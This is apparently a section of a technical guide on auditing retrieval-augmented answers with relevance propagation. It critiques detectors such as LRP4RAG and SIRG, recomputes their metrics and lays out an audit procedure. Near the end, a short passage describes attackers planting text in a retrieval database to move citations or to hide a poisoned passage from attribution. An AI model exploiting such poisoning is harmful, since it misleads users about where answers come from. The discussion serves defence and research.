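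| Test set | Unsupported | Supported | Accuracy of always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-7B | 510 | 479 | 51.6% |
| RAGTruth, Llama-13B | 399 | 590 | 59.7% |
| Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-3B | 735 | 1,265 | 63.3% |

### From relevance matrix to verdict

LRP4RAG runs one backward pass per answer token to fill a relevance matrix whose columns cover only the retrieved context. Each pass starts from the highest logit at that step, which is the answer token's logit only if the model chose its top candidate. LRP4RAG uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, but its printed rule for a product of two matrices omits AttnLRP's division by the output and its factor of one half. Relevance computed exactly as printed therefore wouldn't be conserved, though the code may differ from the formula.

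The method then adds up the relevance of the tokens in each word. After this step, it has two versions. The first pools the word scores into a fixed-length list and trains a standard classifier on it. Hu and colleagues tried a random forest, a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network and an LSTM (a network that reads sequences).

The other version needs no training and works with sentences:

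1. Average the word relevance in each sentence and keep the top 20% of sentences. This is the internal evidence.
2. Ask a language model to score the sentences for importance and pick out the best ones without rewriting them. This is the explicit evidence.
3. Have the language model compare the internal evidence with the explicit evidence, then compare each of them with the answer, and finally decide whether the answer is unsupported.

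The comparison is based on the idea that an answer is suspect when the evidence a model names differs from what it used to produce the answer. For example, when asked whom John Evelyn supported in the English Civil War, a model named the right part of the context as evidence, but the relevance for its wrong answer fell on other text.

On Dolly-15k with Qwen2.5-3B, the trained version took 13.68 seconds per sample and the language-model version took 21.21 seconds. Relevance propagation took most of the time, at 0.131 seconds per answer token, compared with 0.045 seconds for generating it. Having the language model choose sentences added about 7 seconds. Larger models and longer prompts would take longer.

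### Average relevance as a detector

Before building either version, Hu and colleagues found that median total relevance was higher for supported answers than for unsupported ones on both Llama models. They then scaled each answer's relevance to between 0 and 1, averaged it over tokens, and classified the answer as unsupported if the average was below a threshold.

For Llama-7B, a threshold of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 60.16%, 8.6 points better than labeling every answer unsupported. For Llama-13B, the best accuracy in the main results was 59.36%, slightly worse than the 59.7% from labeling every answer supported. An appendix lists a better threshold with 60.37% accuracy, or about 597 correct labels compared with the baseline's 590. But the threshold search used the same answers that were used to measure accuracy, so a gain of seven is not evidence of a real improvement.

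The way they averaged may be part of the problem. Suppose they used the most common scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, and kept negative relevance. If one answer's context tokens nearly all score close to zero, with a high of 6 and a low of −4, then zero maps to 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, and the average is also about 0.4. If a second answer has similar scores but a high of 12, zero maps to 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, and the average drops to about 0.25. The second answer draws more strongly on one word of the context, perhaps the word it copied, but its lower average makes it look less supported.

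### Recomputing the published results

LRP4RAG's headline figures are for its two full versions. They are hard to interpret because precision, recall and F1 depend on which class counts as positive. Hu and colleagues define the positive class as "normal", meaning supported. But using the class sizes to calculate the number of right and wrong verdicts behind each row shows that, on RAGTruth, not every row fits that definition.

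Take the language-model version on Llama-13B, with a precision of 77.14%, a recall of 74.58% and an accuracy of 71.70%. If "supported" is the positive class, then:

- 0.7458 × 590 = 440 supported answers correctly passed, so it wrongly flagged 150;
- 440 ÷ 0.7714 = 570 answers passed in total, so 130 of them were unsupported;
- 399 − 130 = 269 unsupported answers caught;
- (440 + 269) ÷ 989 = 71.7% accuracy, as published.

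With "unsupported" as the positive class, the same precision and recall would imply an accuracy of 80.8%, which is far from the published figure.

The trained classifiers' results, by contrast, fit only if "unsupported" is the positive class. On Llama-13B, the LSTM has a precision of 68.26%, a recall of 47.19% and an accuracy of 69.87%. On this reading, it caught 0.4719 × 399 = 188 unsupported answers and flagged 188 ÷ 0.6826 = 276 answers in total, 88 of them wrongly. It correctly left the other 502 supported answers unflagged, so its accuracy would be (188 + 502) ÷ 989 = 69.8%, close to the reported figure. The opposite reading would give 55.4%. The threshold results also treat "unsupported" as positive, since their recall rises with the threshold. A higher threshold flags more answers as unsupported, so the recall of supported answers could not rise.

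The published F1 scores of the two versions therefore describe different classes and can't be compared directly. For a detector of unsupported answers, "unsupported" is the natural positive class. On that class, the language-model version's F1 for Llama-13B is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 269}{2 \times 269 + 150 + 130} = \frac{538}{818} \approx 66\%,$$

rather than 75.86%. The table gives the same calculation for the language-model version and for the classifier with the highest F1 on each Llama model.

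| Generator and version | Unsupported caught | Supported wrongly flagged | Published F1 | F1 on unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, SVM | 368 of 510 | 163 of 479 | 70.64% | 71% |
| Llama-7B, language model | 363 of 510 | 116 of 479 | 73.54% | 73% |
| Llama-13B, LSTM | 188 of 399 | 88 of 590 | 55.56% | 56% |
| Llama-13B, language model | 269 of 399 | 150 of 590 | 75.86% | 66% |

The language-model version still leads on Llama-13B, but by 10 points instead of 20. It also misses about a third of the unsupported answers and wrongly flags a quarter of the supported ones. These false flags are a bigger problem for a system whose answers are mostly supported.

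The mix-up also led to a wrong interpretation. On Llama-13B, the LSTM flagged only 276 answers as hallucinated when 399 were unsupported, and it missed more than half of those 399. It therefore flagged too few answers, but Hu and colleagues conclude from the drop in recall to around 50% that the classifiers tend to call answers hallucinated.

Some of the baseline results in the same comparison are also doubtful. Three uncertainty measures have identical recall and F1 to two decimal places for both Llama models, which is probably a copying error.

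### How much comes from relevance

The trained classifiers are a cleaner test of relevance because it is their only input. On RAGTruth, their results showed a real signal. The SVM reached 69.2% accuracy on Llama-7B, where always giving the more common label scores 51.6%. The LSTM reached 69.9% on Llama-13B, where the same baseline scores 59.7%. But the SVM was the most accurate of the four classifiers on Llama-7B and the least accurate on Llama-13B, while the LSTM was the reverse. Someone choosing a classifier in advance therefore couldn't count on either figure.

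The length of the feature list has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues tried almost 50 lengths on Llama-7B and reported the best result, 69.16% at a length of 220. Lengths of 215 and 235 gave 66.13% and 65.93%. Differences of this size between neighbouring settings look like chance, so choosing the highest result probably overstates the accuracy.

On Dolly-15k with Qwen2.5-3B, the four classifiers scored between 58.5% and 64.2%, while labeling every answer as supported would score 63.3%. That baseline would also have an F1 of 77.5% on supported answers, the positive class in the Dolly-15k results, and none of the classifiers reached that F1. Two older detectors that train a classifier on the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes between layers, did much better on the same samples. SAPLMA scored 70.7%, and SEP, which predicts from the hidden states whether repeated answers would differ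 in meaning, scored 73.1%. Relevance may therefore discard information that the hidden states contain, at least after pooling.

The language-model version reached 77.2% on these samples, so most of its advantage can't come from relevance alone. An ablation removed one comparison at a time:

| Comparison removed | Uses relevance | Published accuracy | Accuracy implied by precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
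| None | | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Internal with explicit evidence | Yes | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| Internal evidence with answer | Yes | 71.5% | 74.4% |
| Explicit evidence with answer | No | 70.2% | 73.0% |

Removing the one comparison that doesn't use relevance lowered performance the most. However, the ablation's published accuracies are inconsistent with its precision and recall. If precision and recall are right, the three removals lowered accuracy by 1.7, 2.1 and 3.6 points, about half the drops in the published accuracies. The last column uses class sizes of 1,265 and 735, which closely fit the classifiers' results on this dataset.

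Both comparisons that use relevance may also help just because they shorten the text, which makes it easier to check however the sentences are chosen. When Hu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B directly whether an answer was hallucinated, it scored 41.3%, because it flagged nearly three quarters of all answers. Any procedure that gave such a weak judge less text and more specific questions might have helped. Isolating the effect of relevance would take two runs that they don't report, one with only the relevance-free comparison and one that replaces the internal evidence with 20% of sentences, chosen at random or by word overlap with the answer.

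The experiments also do not show what relevance would add to a strong judge. On RAGTruth, the prompted judges were Llama-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both long outdated, whereas LRP4RAG used a Qwen model, so its lead could come partly from using a different judge.

### Choosing evidence with a graph of sentences

SIRG, a reasoning-graph detector, uses relevance to choose text, then has a small trained model judge whether the answer is supported. Hu, Li and colleagues, who developed it, argue that averaging relevance over a whole answer, as LRP4RAG does, dilutes the few words that matter with articles, conjunctions and stock phrases, and that taking the maximum instead adds noise. In their heat maps, these linking words drew relevance mainly from the same sentence of the answer, while content words also drew it from the retrieved passages. They suspect that unsupported claims arise when the model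 produces a content word the way it normally produces a linking word.

SIRG computes AttnLRP scores with the LXT library, using the standard rules, including the even split at products. It divides the prompt into sentences and the answer into its lines. Standard language tools then pick out the nouns, verbs, names and negations. If $E_a$ is the set of such content words in answer line $a$, the score of an earlier fragment $s$ is

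$$W_{a,s} = \max_{w \in s}\; \frac{1}{|E_a|} \sum_{e \in E_a} r_{e,w},$$

where $r_{e,w}$ is the relevance of word $w$ for word $e$. Taking the maximum over $s$ prevents a long sentence from diluting its one important word. An earlier fragment can come from the prompt or from the answer so far, which gives a graph of what each line was based on.

SIRG keeps the highest-scoring sources for each line, either a fixed number or all those before the largest drop in score. It joins their text to the line and passes the result to AlignScore, a 124-million-parameter model that other researchers trained to judge whether two texts agree. Hu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned AlignScore on labelled answers. If the model rejects more than a set share of the lines, SIRG flags the whole answer.

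AlignScore receives the chosen sentences but not their relevance scores. SIRG therefore checks whether the text that influenced the answer also entails it. It could flag a supported claim as unsupported if the model recalled the fact from memory and the supporting sentence received too little relevance to be selected.

| RAGTruth generator | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
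| Llama-7B | LRP4RAG, language model | 71.18% | 75.78% | 73.54% |
| Llama-7B | SIRG | 73.64% | 79.83% | 76.61% |
| Llama-13B | LRP4RAG, language model | 77.14% | 74.58% | 75.86% |
| Llama-13B | SIRG | 78.48% | 85.51% | 81.84% |

All these figures treat "supported" as the positive class, so the two methods are comparable in that respect. But Hu, Li and colleagues copied several other baselines from LRP4RAG's results without noticing that the positive class in those rows is "unsupported". They interpret a recall of 92.54% for one GPT-3.5 method as evidence that language models blindly call most answers correct, but the accuracy in the original results implies that this method flagged about 886 of the 989 answers as unsupported.

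SIRG's test set was also much smaller than LRP4RAG's, though the paper doesn't give its size. For Llama-13B, the precision, recall and F1 all match SIRG passing 158 answers, including 124 of 145 supported ones. For Llama-7B, they match it passing 129 answers, including 95 of 119 supported ones. Both sets of counts fit a held-out quarter of the data. If unsupported answers made up their usual share of the test set, SIRG caught about 64 of 98 on Llama-13B and wrongly flagged 21 supported answers. Its F1 on the unsupported class would then be about 70% on Llama-13B and 76% on Llama-7B, which is four and three points above LRP4RAG's. Leads of this size are uncertain with so few answers, and Hu, Li and colleagues kept the training checkpoint with the best F1 without mentioning a separate validation set.

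SIRG's F1 on Dolly-15k was 82.17% with Qwen2.5-3B and 89.71% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 81.71% and 80.80% for LRP4RAG. However, the two methods were tested on different samples. SIRG's were all questions to be answered from a given text, while LRP4RAG's also included classification and brainstorming.

A perturbation test on 100 RAGTruth answers supports SIRG's choice of sources. Restoring the highest-scoring fragments first moved the model's output toward the original much faster than restoring fragments in random order. This is a rare faithfulness test of AttnLRP on real retrieval prompts, but it did not compare AttnLRP with another attribution method, and a keyword search might have picked many of the same sentences.

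The number of sources also raises doubts about how much a precise ranking matters. The results in the table come from the version that cuts at the largest drop, which usually keeps one or two sources. On Llama-13B, F1 rose with the number of sources and peaked at 15 sources. The three passages in the sesame example have only about 20 sentences in total, so using 15 sources would come close to giving AlignScore all the text. Hu, Li and colleagues didn't test AlignScore with all the passages, or with sentences chosen without LRP, so it isn't clear that relevance contributed to the result.

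### Detectors that compare two prompts

Other recent detectors look for the effect of the passages by changing them. LUMINA, from Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, runs the model on the same answer twice, once with the retrieved passages and once with random ones. If the predictions for the next token hardly differ, the model probably made little use of the passages. To measure the difference, LUMINA uses a distance between distributions called maximum mean discrepancy, applied to the vectors that represent the tokens. With the default settings, this works out to

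$$E_t = \tfrac12\, \lVert \bar e_{\text{retrieved}} - \bar e_{\text{random}} \rVert^2 ,$$

where each $\bar e$ is the average of all token vectors, scaled to length one and weighted by the predicted probabilities. Swapping "1973" for "1932" thus counts for less than swapping it for an unrelated word, because the vectors of two years are likely to be similar.

A second score, $I_t$, is meant to capture the use of parametric memory. LUMINA converts the vector after each layer into token probabilities and compares the eventual top token's probability at that layer with its final probability. If "1973" has a probability of 0.1 after layer 30 and ends at 0.9, that layer adds (1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 30 = 26.7 to the raw total. LUMINA then adjusts the total for the uncertainty of the layers' predictions. Yeh and colleagues treat a late rise in probability as a sign that the model added knowledge of its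 own. The answer's final score is the average of $\tfrac12 I_t - \tfrac12 E_t$ over its tokens, and a high score suggests an unsupported answer.

They tested whether each score tracks what it should. For instance, $E_t$ should be higher with passages than without, and $I_t$ should be higher without. All four predictions held on all four models. But with more than 65,000 tokens, even a slight average difference would be statistically significant, so the tests don't show that the scores are reliable for a single answer. A late decision may also have other causes. Kahardipraja and colleagues found that relevance on the copied answer peaks in Llama's later layers, so a copied fact can settle late too.

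The table shows each detector's AUC for telling unsupported answers from supported ones, where 0.5 is chance. HalluRAG is a set of questions and answers based on Wikipedia. ReDeEP is an earlier detector that also compares how much the model uses the passages with how much it uses its memory, but it requires the user to select particular heads and layers. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each token.

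| Test set and generator | Entropy | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2-7B | 0.696 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2-13B | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 3-8B | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
| HalluRAG, Llama 2-7B | 0.910 | 0.677 | 0.915 |
| HalluRAG, Llama 2-13B | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.917 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.919 | 0.787 | 0.990 |

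LUMINA is the most consistent of the three, but plain uncertainty comes close in several rows and needs only one forward pass. Yeh and colleagues examined 40 of LUMINA's errors on RAGTruth and traced most of them to wrong labels or poor passages. If that holds for the whole set, no detector can score near 100% on it, and small differences between detectors mean little.

CORTEX, the method of Furumai and colleagues, works at the level of tokens. It runs an open model on the question and answer with and without the passages, and subtracts the final-layer vectors at each answer token:

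$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}.$$

A small neural network learns from labelled tokens which of these differences are associated with unsupported text. Its input also includes $\Delta h_i$ minus the attention-weighted average of the differences at earlier answer tokens. A final step smooths the scores, since annotators usually mark whole phrases rather than single tokens. CORTEX beat five baselines, including SAPLMA, at finding unsupported tokens on HalluRAG and the question-answering part of RAGTruth with each of three open models.

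The published figures don't show whether relevance-based detectors perform better than LUMINA and CORTEX. LRP4RAG and SIRG report precision and recall for whole answers, LUMINA reports AUC over all of RAGTruth's tasks, and CORTEX is mainly a token-level method. Neither LUMINA nor CORTEX used LRP4RAG or SIRG as a baseline.

LUMINA and CORTEX can also score an answer that a different model wrote. On RAGTruth, LUMINA performed at least about as well on Llama 3-8B's answers when it used Llama 2-7B as when it used Llama 3-8B itself. CORTEX treats every answer as if it came from a closed model. This is convenient for auditors, but the scores measure how much the passages change the way another model processes the answer, not how much they influenced the original computation. That is closer to measuring whether the passages support the answer, which may be why the scores predict the annotators'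 labels so well.

### Supported answers with low relevance, unsupported answers with high relevance

Relevance reflects the computation that produced the answer, so a passage can receive high relevance without supporting the answer, or support it and receive little. If the model recalls "1973" from training although passage 1 also gives the date, the passage may receive little relevance, and a detector that equates low relevance with hallucination will then flag a fully supported answer. Such cases should become more common as models learn more of the passages' content in training.

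Low relevance can also mean that a claim depends on the passages through earlier answer tokens, as "Whitlam" depended on "1973" in the prime minister example. Furumai and colleagues designed CORTEX to account for this indirect influence. LRP4RAG's matrix leaves out the answer tokens, so it can't distinguish an indirectly supported claim from an invented one. SIRG helps by keeping earlier answer lines as possible sources, but a claim may then pass the AlignScore check because it agrees with an earlier unsupported one.

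Relevance can also be low or high for reasons unrelated to evidence. Total relevance starts from the logit, so an answer the model is less confident in may have less relevance to distribute. The difference that Hu and colleagues found between supported and unsupported answers could therefore partly reflect the model's confidence. Comparing answers with similar logits would test this.

High relevance on the right sentence doesn't guarantee a supported claim, because the model can still misuse the sentence. One Dolly-15k question was about the two oldest schools in California. The sentences with the highest relevance included both schools, but the answer was wrong. A model can also read the correct date and attach it to the wrong building, or miss the word "not".

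The sesame answer shows how a model can add an unsupported detail to information from a relevant passage. SIRG's graph traces the line about sesame milk mainly to passages 1 and 3 and to earlier parts of the answer, but the answer cites passage 2. Passage 1 mentions making sesame milk, so its relevance is justified. But it doesn't explain how to make it, and a score for the whole passage can't show that the model supplied the method itself.

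## Carrying out a grounding audit

A grounding audit needs relevance scores to indicate which passages the model used, and a separate check of whether those passages support its claims. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have tested separately. It isn't an established standard, and those tests don't show how well the steps work together.

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
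2. For each claim, have a reader or an entailment model decide which passages support it, before anyone looks at relevance scores.
3. Compute passage relevance for the tokens that carry the claim.
4. Remove the highest-scoring passages and the cited passage, alone and together, and measure the change in the same target.
5. Record the settings so that someone else can repeat the audit.

### What each step needs

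The model's citations don't reliably show which parts of an answer are claims. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attached citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but not to "three months", the answer to the question. The auditor should start with that answer and write it out as a full claim ("In *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months"), because a reader can't check "three months" without the context.

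The choice of tool makes a large difference to the support check. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared several tools on 2,700 RAGTruth responses. MiniCheck, an entailment model, had an AUC of 0.663. The paper's own method runs the passages, question and response through a separate open model, averages that model's hidden states over the response, and applies a simple trained classifier. Its AUC was 0.879 to 0.894 across four models. Asking the same models directly whether any part of the response was unsupported gave AUCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The classifier had the advantage of training on RAGTruth's own labels, and all these scores are for whole responses rather than individual claims, so a person should still judge the claims that matter most.

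The auditor needs a relevance target that distinguishes the claim from its alternatives, such as the logit of "1973" minus that of "1932". The safest default is to sum the relevance scores and list the question and the first token separately.

Removing passages can mislead when they repeat each other, so the auditor may need the value swap that Abbas and colleagues used, which changes a date or number in the passages and reruns the question. The swap has to include titles. Their first version changed the text of a passage but not titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics", so the original year was still in the model's input, and the measured reliance on memory came out about twice as high. A large model's answer may also flag the edit. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false value and the original, and added that the source looked wrong.

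If the model produces the same claim when the question is run without passages, there is reason to suspect that the claim came from memory, but this doesn't prove it. In the swap test, 13.2% of the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the claims that it couldn't.

The answer's probability doesn't show whether the model drew on memory or the passages unless the auditor compares runs with and without the passages. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, the probability of the disputed value with the passages in the prompt distinguished the two sources no better than chance on five of six models. The change in the model's uncertainty at that token when the passages were removed distinguished them with an average AUC of 0.79. LRP also works on the run with the passages present, but it uses the model's internal computation rather than its final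 probabilities. Abbas and colleagues didn't test LRP, so their results don't show whether it would do better.

The record should name the model weights and their numerical precision, the LRP variant and software version, the target and its rival, the aggregation rule, and the full prompt with its passages in order. Software versions matter because two auditors could both report "AttnLRP on Qwen3" after running different code. LXT's package page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists a single tested combination of versions and includes a warning that attribution for Qwen3 is skewed toward the first token. Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the toolkit behind Tan and colleagues' study of benchmark failures, adds its own code for Qwen3 and requires a newer version of the Transformers library than the one LXT lists.

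The right LRP variant can depend on the model. LXT's *Quickstart* recommends a contrastive target for GPT-2 because its logits are mostly negative and the signs in a relevance map can flip, especially with short prompts. It also mentions CP-LRP as an alternative.

### Four combinations of influence and support

The results of steps 2 to 4 place each passage in one of four groups for a given claim.

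| Did the passage influence the claim? | Does it support the claim? | What this suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model used evidence that backs the claim, perhaps along with memory | Check whether the passage itself is reliable |
| Yes | No | The model misread the passage, or added something to it | Correct the claim, and see which words received the relevance |
| No | Yes | The claim came from another passage or from memory | Look for the real source with a value swap, and correct the citation |
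| No | No | The passage has nothing to do with the claim | If this holds for every passage, remove the claim or find a source for it |

The auditor should record "no" for a passage's influence only if its relevance is low and removing it, both alone and with any duplicates, changes little. If the relevance and removal results disagree, the auditor should record the influence as undetermined. A claim that draws on two passages should also be checked against both together, because neither may support it alone.

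The case in the third row is the hardest to notice in ordinary use, because the answer is right and a reader who checks the citation will find that it supports the answer.

### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose the retriever returns the three earlier passages about Sydney and a fourth from a travel guide, which also says that the Opera House opened in 1973. The model answers "1973" and cites passage 1. A reader confirms that passages 1 and 4 both support the claim.

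The target is the logit of "1973" minus the logit of "1932", which is 6.0 with the full prompt. All the numbers here are made up.

| Passages | Relevance | Target after removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opening date, cited) | 0.3 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 (design competition) | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 3 (bridge) | −0.4 | 6.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 (travel guide, same date) | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
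| All four | 3.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The question and the instructions receive another 0.8, and the propagation rules absorb the remaining 2.0.

Relevance points to the travel guide rather than the cited passage. Removing the guide lowers the target by only 1.1, as expected if the model could use passage 1 instead. Removing both lowers it by 4.5, so the model needed the date from at least one of them, but removal can't show which.

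The auditor therefore edits the year. When only the travel guide is changed to say "1975", the model answers 1975. When only passage 1 is changed, it still answers 1973. When both are changed, it answers 1975, so it probably didn't answer from memory. The first two edits show only which passage the model follows when the two conflict, but they agree with the relevance scores, and together the results make the travel guide the likely source.

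The answer can stay, but the citation should point to passage 4. The system relied on the travel guide even though passage 1 had the right date, so an error in the guide would have reached the user.

If the model had still answered 1973 after the edit to both passages, the date would probably have come from its memory. Passage 1 would still be good evidence for the date, but not its source. The auditor should then check questions whose answers change over time, such as prices or who holds an office, because a model that relies on its memory over the passages may give an outdated answer even when a passage contains newer information.

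### How often citations misstate their source

Wallat and colleagues tested for this kind of citation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase came back in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those cases they counted how often the model cited the altered passage for it:

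- 12% when the altered passage was a random one;
- 57% when the retriever had returned the passage but the model hadn't cited it;
- 55% when the model had cited the passage for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage after a phrase was planted in it, and ordinary passages don't contain planted phrases. The experiment also had no control run without the phrase.

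Khan and Bhuyan added that control when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, and it mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in 100% of cases, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected only passages it cited. With the planted words, it cited them in 79% to 90% of cases. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

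The control rate was zero for passages that the model hadn't cited, so the planted words caused the 9% to 15% rate that Khan and Bhuyan found on Wikipedia questions. But they admit that a model that cites a passage containing the planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explains the result.

Newer training methods may not fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse, by 3 points on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and it didn't let the agents run their own searches. But a reward for correct answers doesn't reward a model for citing the passage it used.

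Abbas and colleagues checked how often models gave citations for claims that the swap test had traced to memory. On the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from memory or the passages.

Van Dort and Heuss offer a possible explanation based on the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values between the runs to see which ones switched the citation on or off. Early layers seemed to mark a name that occurs in both the document and the question, and later layers turned this into a decision to cite. The model's representation of the answer was not among the main causes. Amplifying the components behind citing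 by 20% produced over 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. This suggests that citing can happen alongside answering rather than depend on it. But they studied one model with one document at a time and didn't map the components that produce the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than these results suggest.

### How base rates affect review work

Most organizations could not run the full procedure on every answer, so they would normally use a detector to select which ones to review. In a test on Llama-7B, where about half of the answers were unsupported, the language-model version of Hu and colleagues' LRP4RAG caught 71% of the unsupported answers and flagged 24% of the supported ones. Better generators produce fewer unsupported answers, and in RAGTruth only 9.3% of GPT-4's responses had unsupported content.

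Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported. The detector flags 71 of them, along with about 218 of the 900 supported answers, so only about a quarter of its 289 flags are correct. The table applies the same two rates to other proportions of unsupported answers.

| Unsupported answers per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Unsupported answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
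| 20 | 14 | 237 | 6% | 6 |
| 100 | 71 | 218 | 25% | 29 |
| 300 | 214 | 170 | 56% | 86 |
| 500 | 356 | 121 | 75% | 144 |

If 100 of the 1,000 answers are unsupported, a reviewer reads about four flagged answers for each unsupported one found, compared with ten when choosing at random. At ten minutes per answer, reading the flagged answers takes about 48 hours, compared with 167 for all 1,000. But the detector misses 29 unsupported answers, about 4% of the 711 it doesn't flag. Reading a random 100 of those 711 would take another 17 hours and should turn up around four unsupported answers, which gives the auditor a rough estimate of how many the detector misses.

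At this base rate, the detector would have to flag only about 8% of good answers, instead of 24%, for half of its flags to be right. The false alarms are also a reason to check support before computing relevance. If the reader finds that the passages support every claim, a review only about grounding can stop there, without any backward passes or removals.

Whether flagging is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error. If missing a bad answer costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm, Abbas and colleagues show that flagging pays only when

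$$\text{precision} > \frac{1}{1+c},$$

where precision is the share of flags that are right. At 25%, a missed answer has to cost more than about three times as much as a false alarm. With only 20 unsupported answers per 1,000, it has to cost about 17 times as much. Abbas and colleagues applied the rule to their own detector of claims from memory. Its precision never exceeded 45%, so with equal costs, flagging did more harm than good on all six models.

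These calculations assume that the detector's two rates stay the same when the generator improves. That may be optimistic, because the remaining errors could be harder to spot. Rathmayr and colleagues report that their classifier had an F1 score of 0.40 on real answers from two generators with unsupported content in about 10% of responses, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 over all six generators.

### Closed models and substitute explainers

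An auditor can still test a closed model by removing passages. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive tool that removes combinations of passages, starting with the smallest, until the answer changes. Among combinations of the same size, it can use the retriever's scores to choose which to try first, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

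The tool also changes the order of the passages. In one demonstration, Llama 2, asked to name the best of three tennis players, answered Roger Federer because of the first document, which ranked players by match wins. When that document moved to second place, the answer became Novak Djokovic. Removing a passage also moves the later ones forward, so testing the order separately can help an auditor tell whether the missing text caused a change in the answer.

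With a closed model, it is easier to check whether the retrieved passages support an answer than whether they influenced it. Rathmayr and colleagues' classifier uses only the finished text, and they estimate that leaving a generator out of the classifier's training data lowers its AUC by about 0.02. But running LRP on the open model behind such a classifier wouldn't explain the closed model.

Choosing a substitute model of similar size doesn't solve this. In Abbas and colleagues' swap tests, 15.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's claims came from memory, compared with 8.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's. If two open models of nearly the same size differ this much, an explanation from one is weak evidence about the other, and even weaker evidence about a closed model of unknown size.

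### Quantized weights and fused attention

Many systems store their weights in 4 bits to save memory. According to LXT, its library works on such models if it sums relevance in the 16-bit bfloat16 format. Debug-XAI also supports 4-bit models. Neither provides a test of how much quantization changes the relevance maps. Results from a different method give some reason for concern. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained their classifier at one precision and used it at another, its AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. LRP has no trained classifier, so the effect may be smaller, but the auditor should use the same precision as the deployed system and compare a few maps with those from the unquantized model.

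AttnLRP can still be used with fused attention, such as FlashAttention, which doesn't store the attention weights. AttnLRP leaves the ordinary softmax gradient unchanged, and fused code already computes that gradient. The method in LXT's documentation therefore only halves the gradient at the queries, the keys and the attention output.

Software for serving models usually doesn't record what a backward pass needs, so the auditor has to load the same weights into other software and replay the logged prompt and answer. If the answer's tokens get clearly different probabilities in the replay than in the original run, the replay doesn't match the original computation closely enough, and its relevance maps may not apply to the original run.

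### Planted text and misleading scores

Anyone who can add text to the retriever's database may be able to change the attribution as well as the answer. Khan and Bhuyan moved citations with four copied words, and van Dort and Heuss warn that knowing what triggers a citation could help someone insert misleading ones. Both studies concern the citations that a model writes, and neither tested whether the same tricks would change LRP scores.

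The way LRP works suggests that a passage that merely repeats a name can collect relevance for a fact the model recalls from memory. The support check would catch this, which is another reason not to turn relevance directly into citations.

Tracing a passage that an attacker planted to cause a false answer is the opposite task, because the attacker wants the passage to score low. The attacker could try to do this by planting several copies, which is another reason to group duplicates before removal. The tests of LRP4RAG and SIRG used ordinary passages, so they don't show whether relevance scores can be used to find planted ones.

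### People using the results

The published evaluations of LRP4RAG and SIRG measure accuracy against labels or the effects of changing the prompt, not whether relevance scores help people audit answers better or faster. Debug-XAI offers an interactive viewer for relevance maps, but its documentation describes analyses of benchmark failures rather than a user study or a deployed RAG system. RAGE was a conference demonstration. An organization that adopts LRP for audits should therefore treat its first use as a trial and have some reviewers work without the scores for comparison.

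Annotators in the study by Tan and colleagues often disagreed at first about what a relevance map showed. People also find it difficult to judge the source of an answer from the text alone. Abbas and colleagues gave three annotators 120 questions with the edited passages and the model's answers, without telling them which value was in dispute. Their majority verdict matched the swap test in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators thought the answer came from the model's memory although the model had reported the false value from the passage, and in 15 of those the model had also objected to the source. Reviewers need a clear rule for such answers before they start, because an answer can follow a passage and dispute it at the same time.
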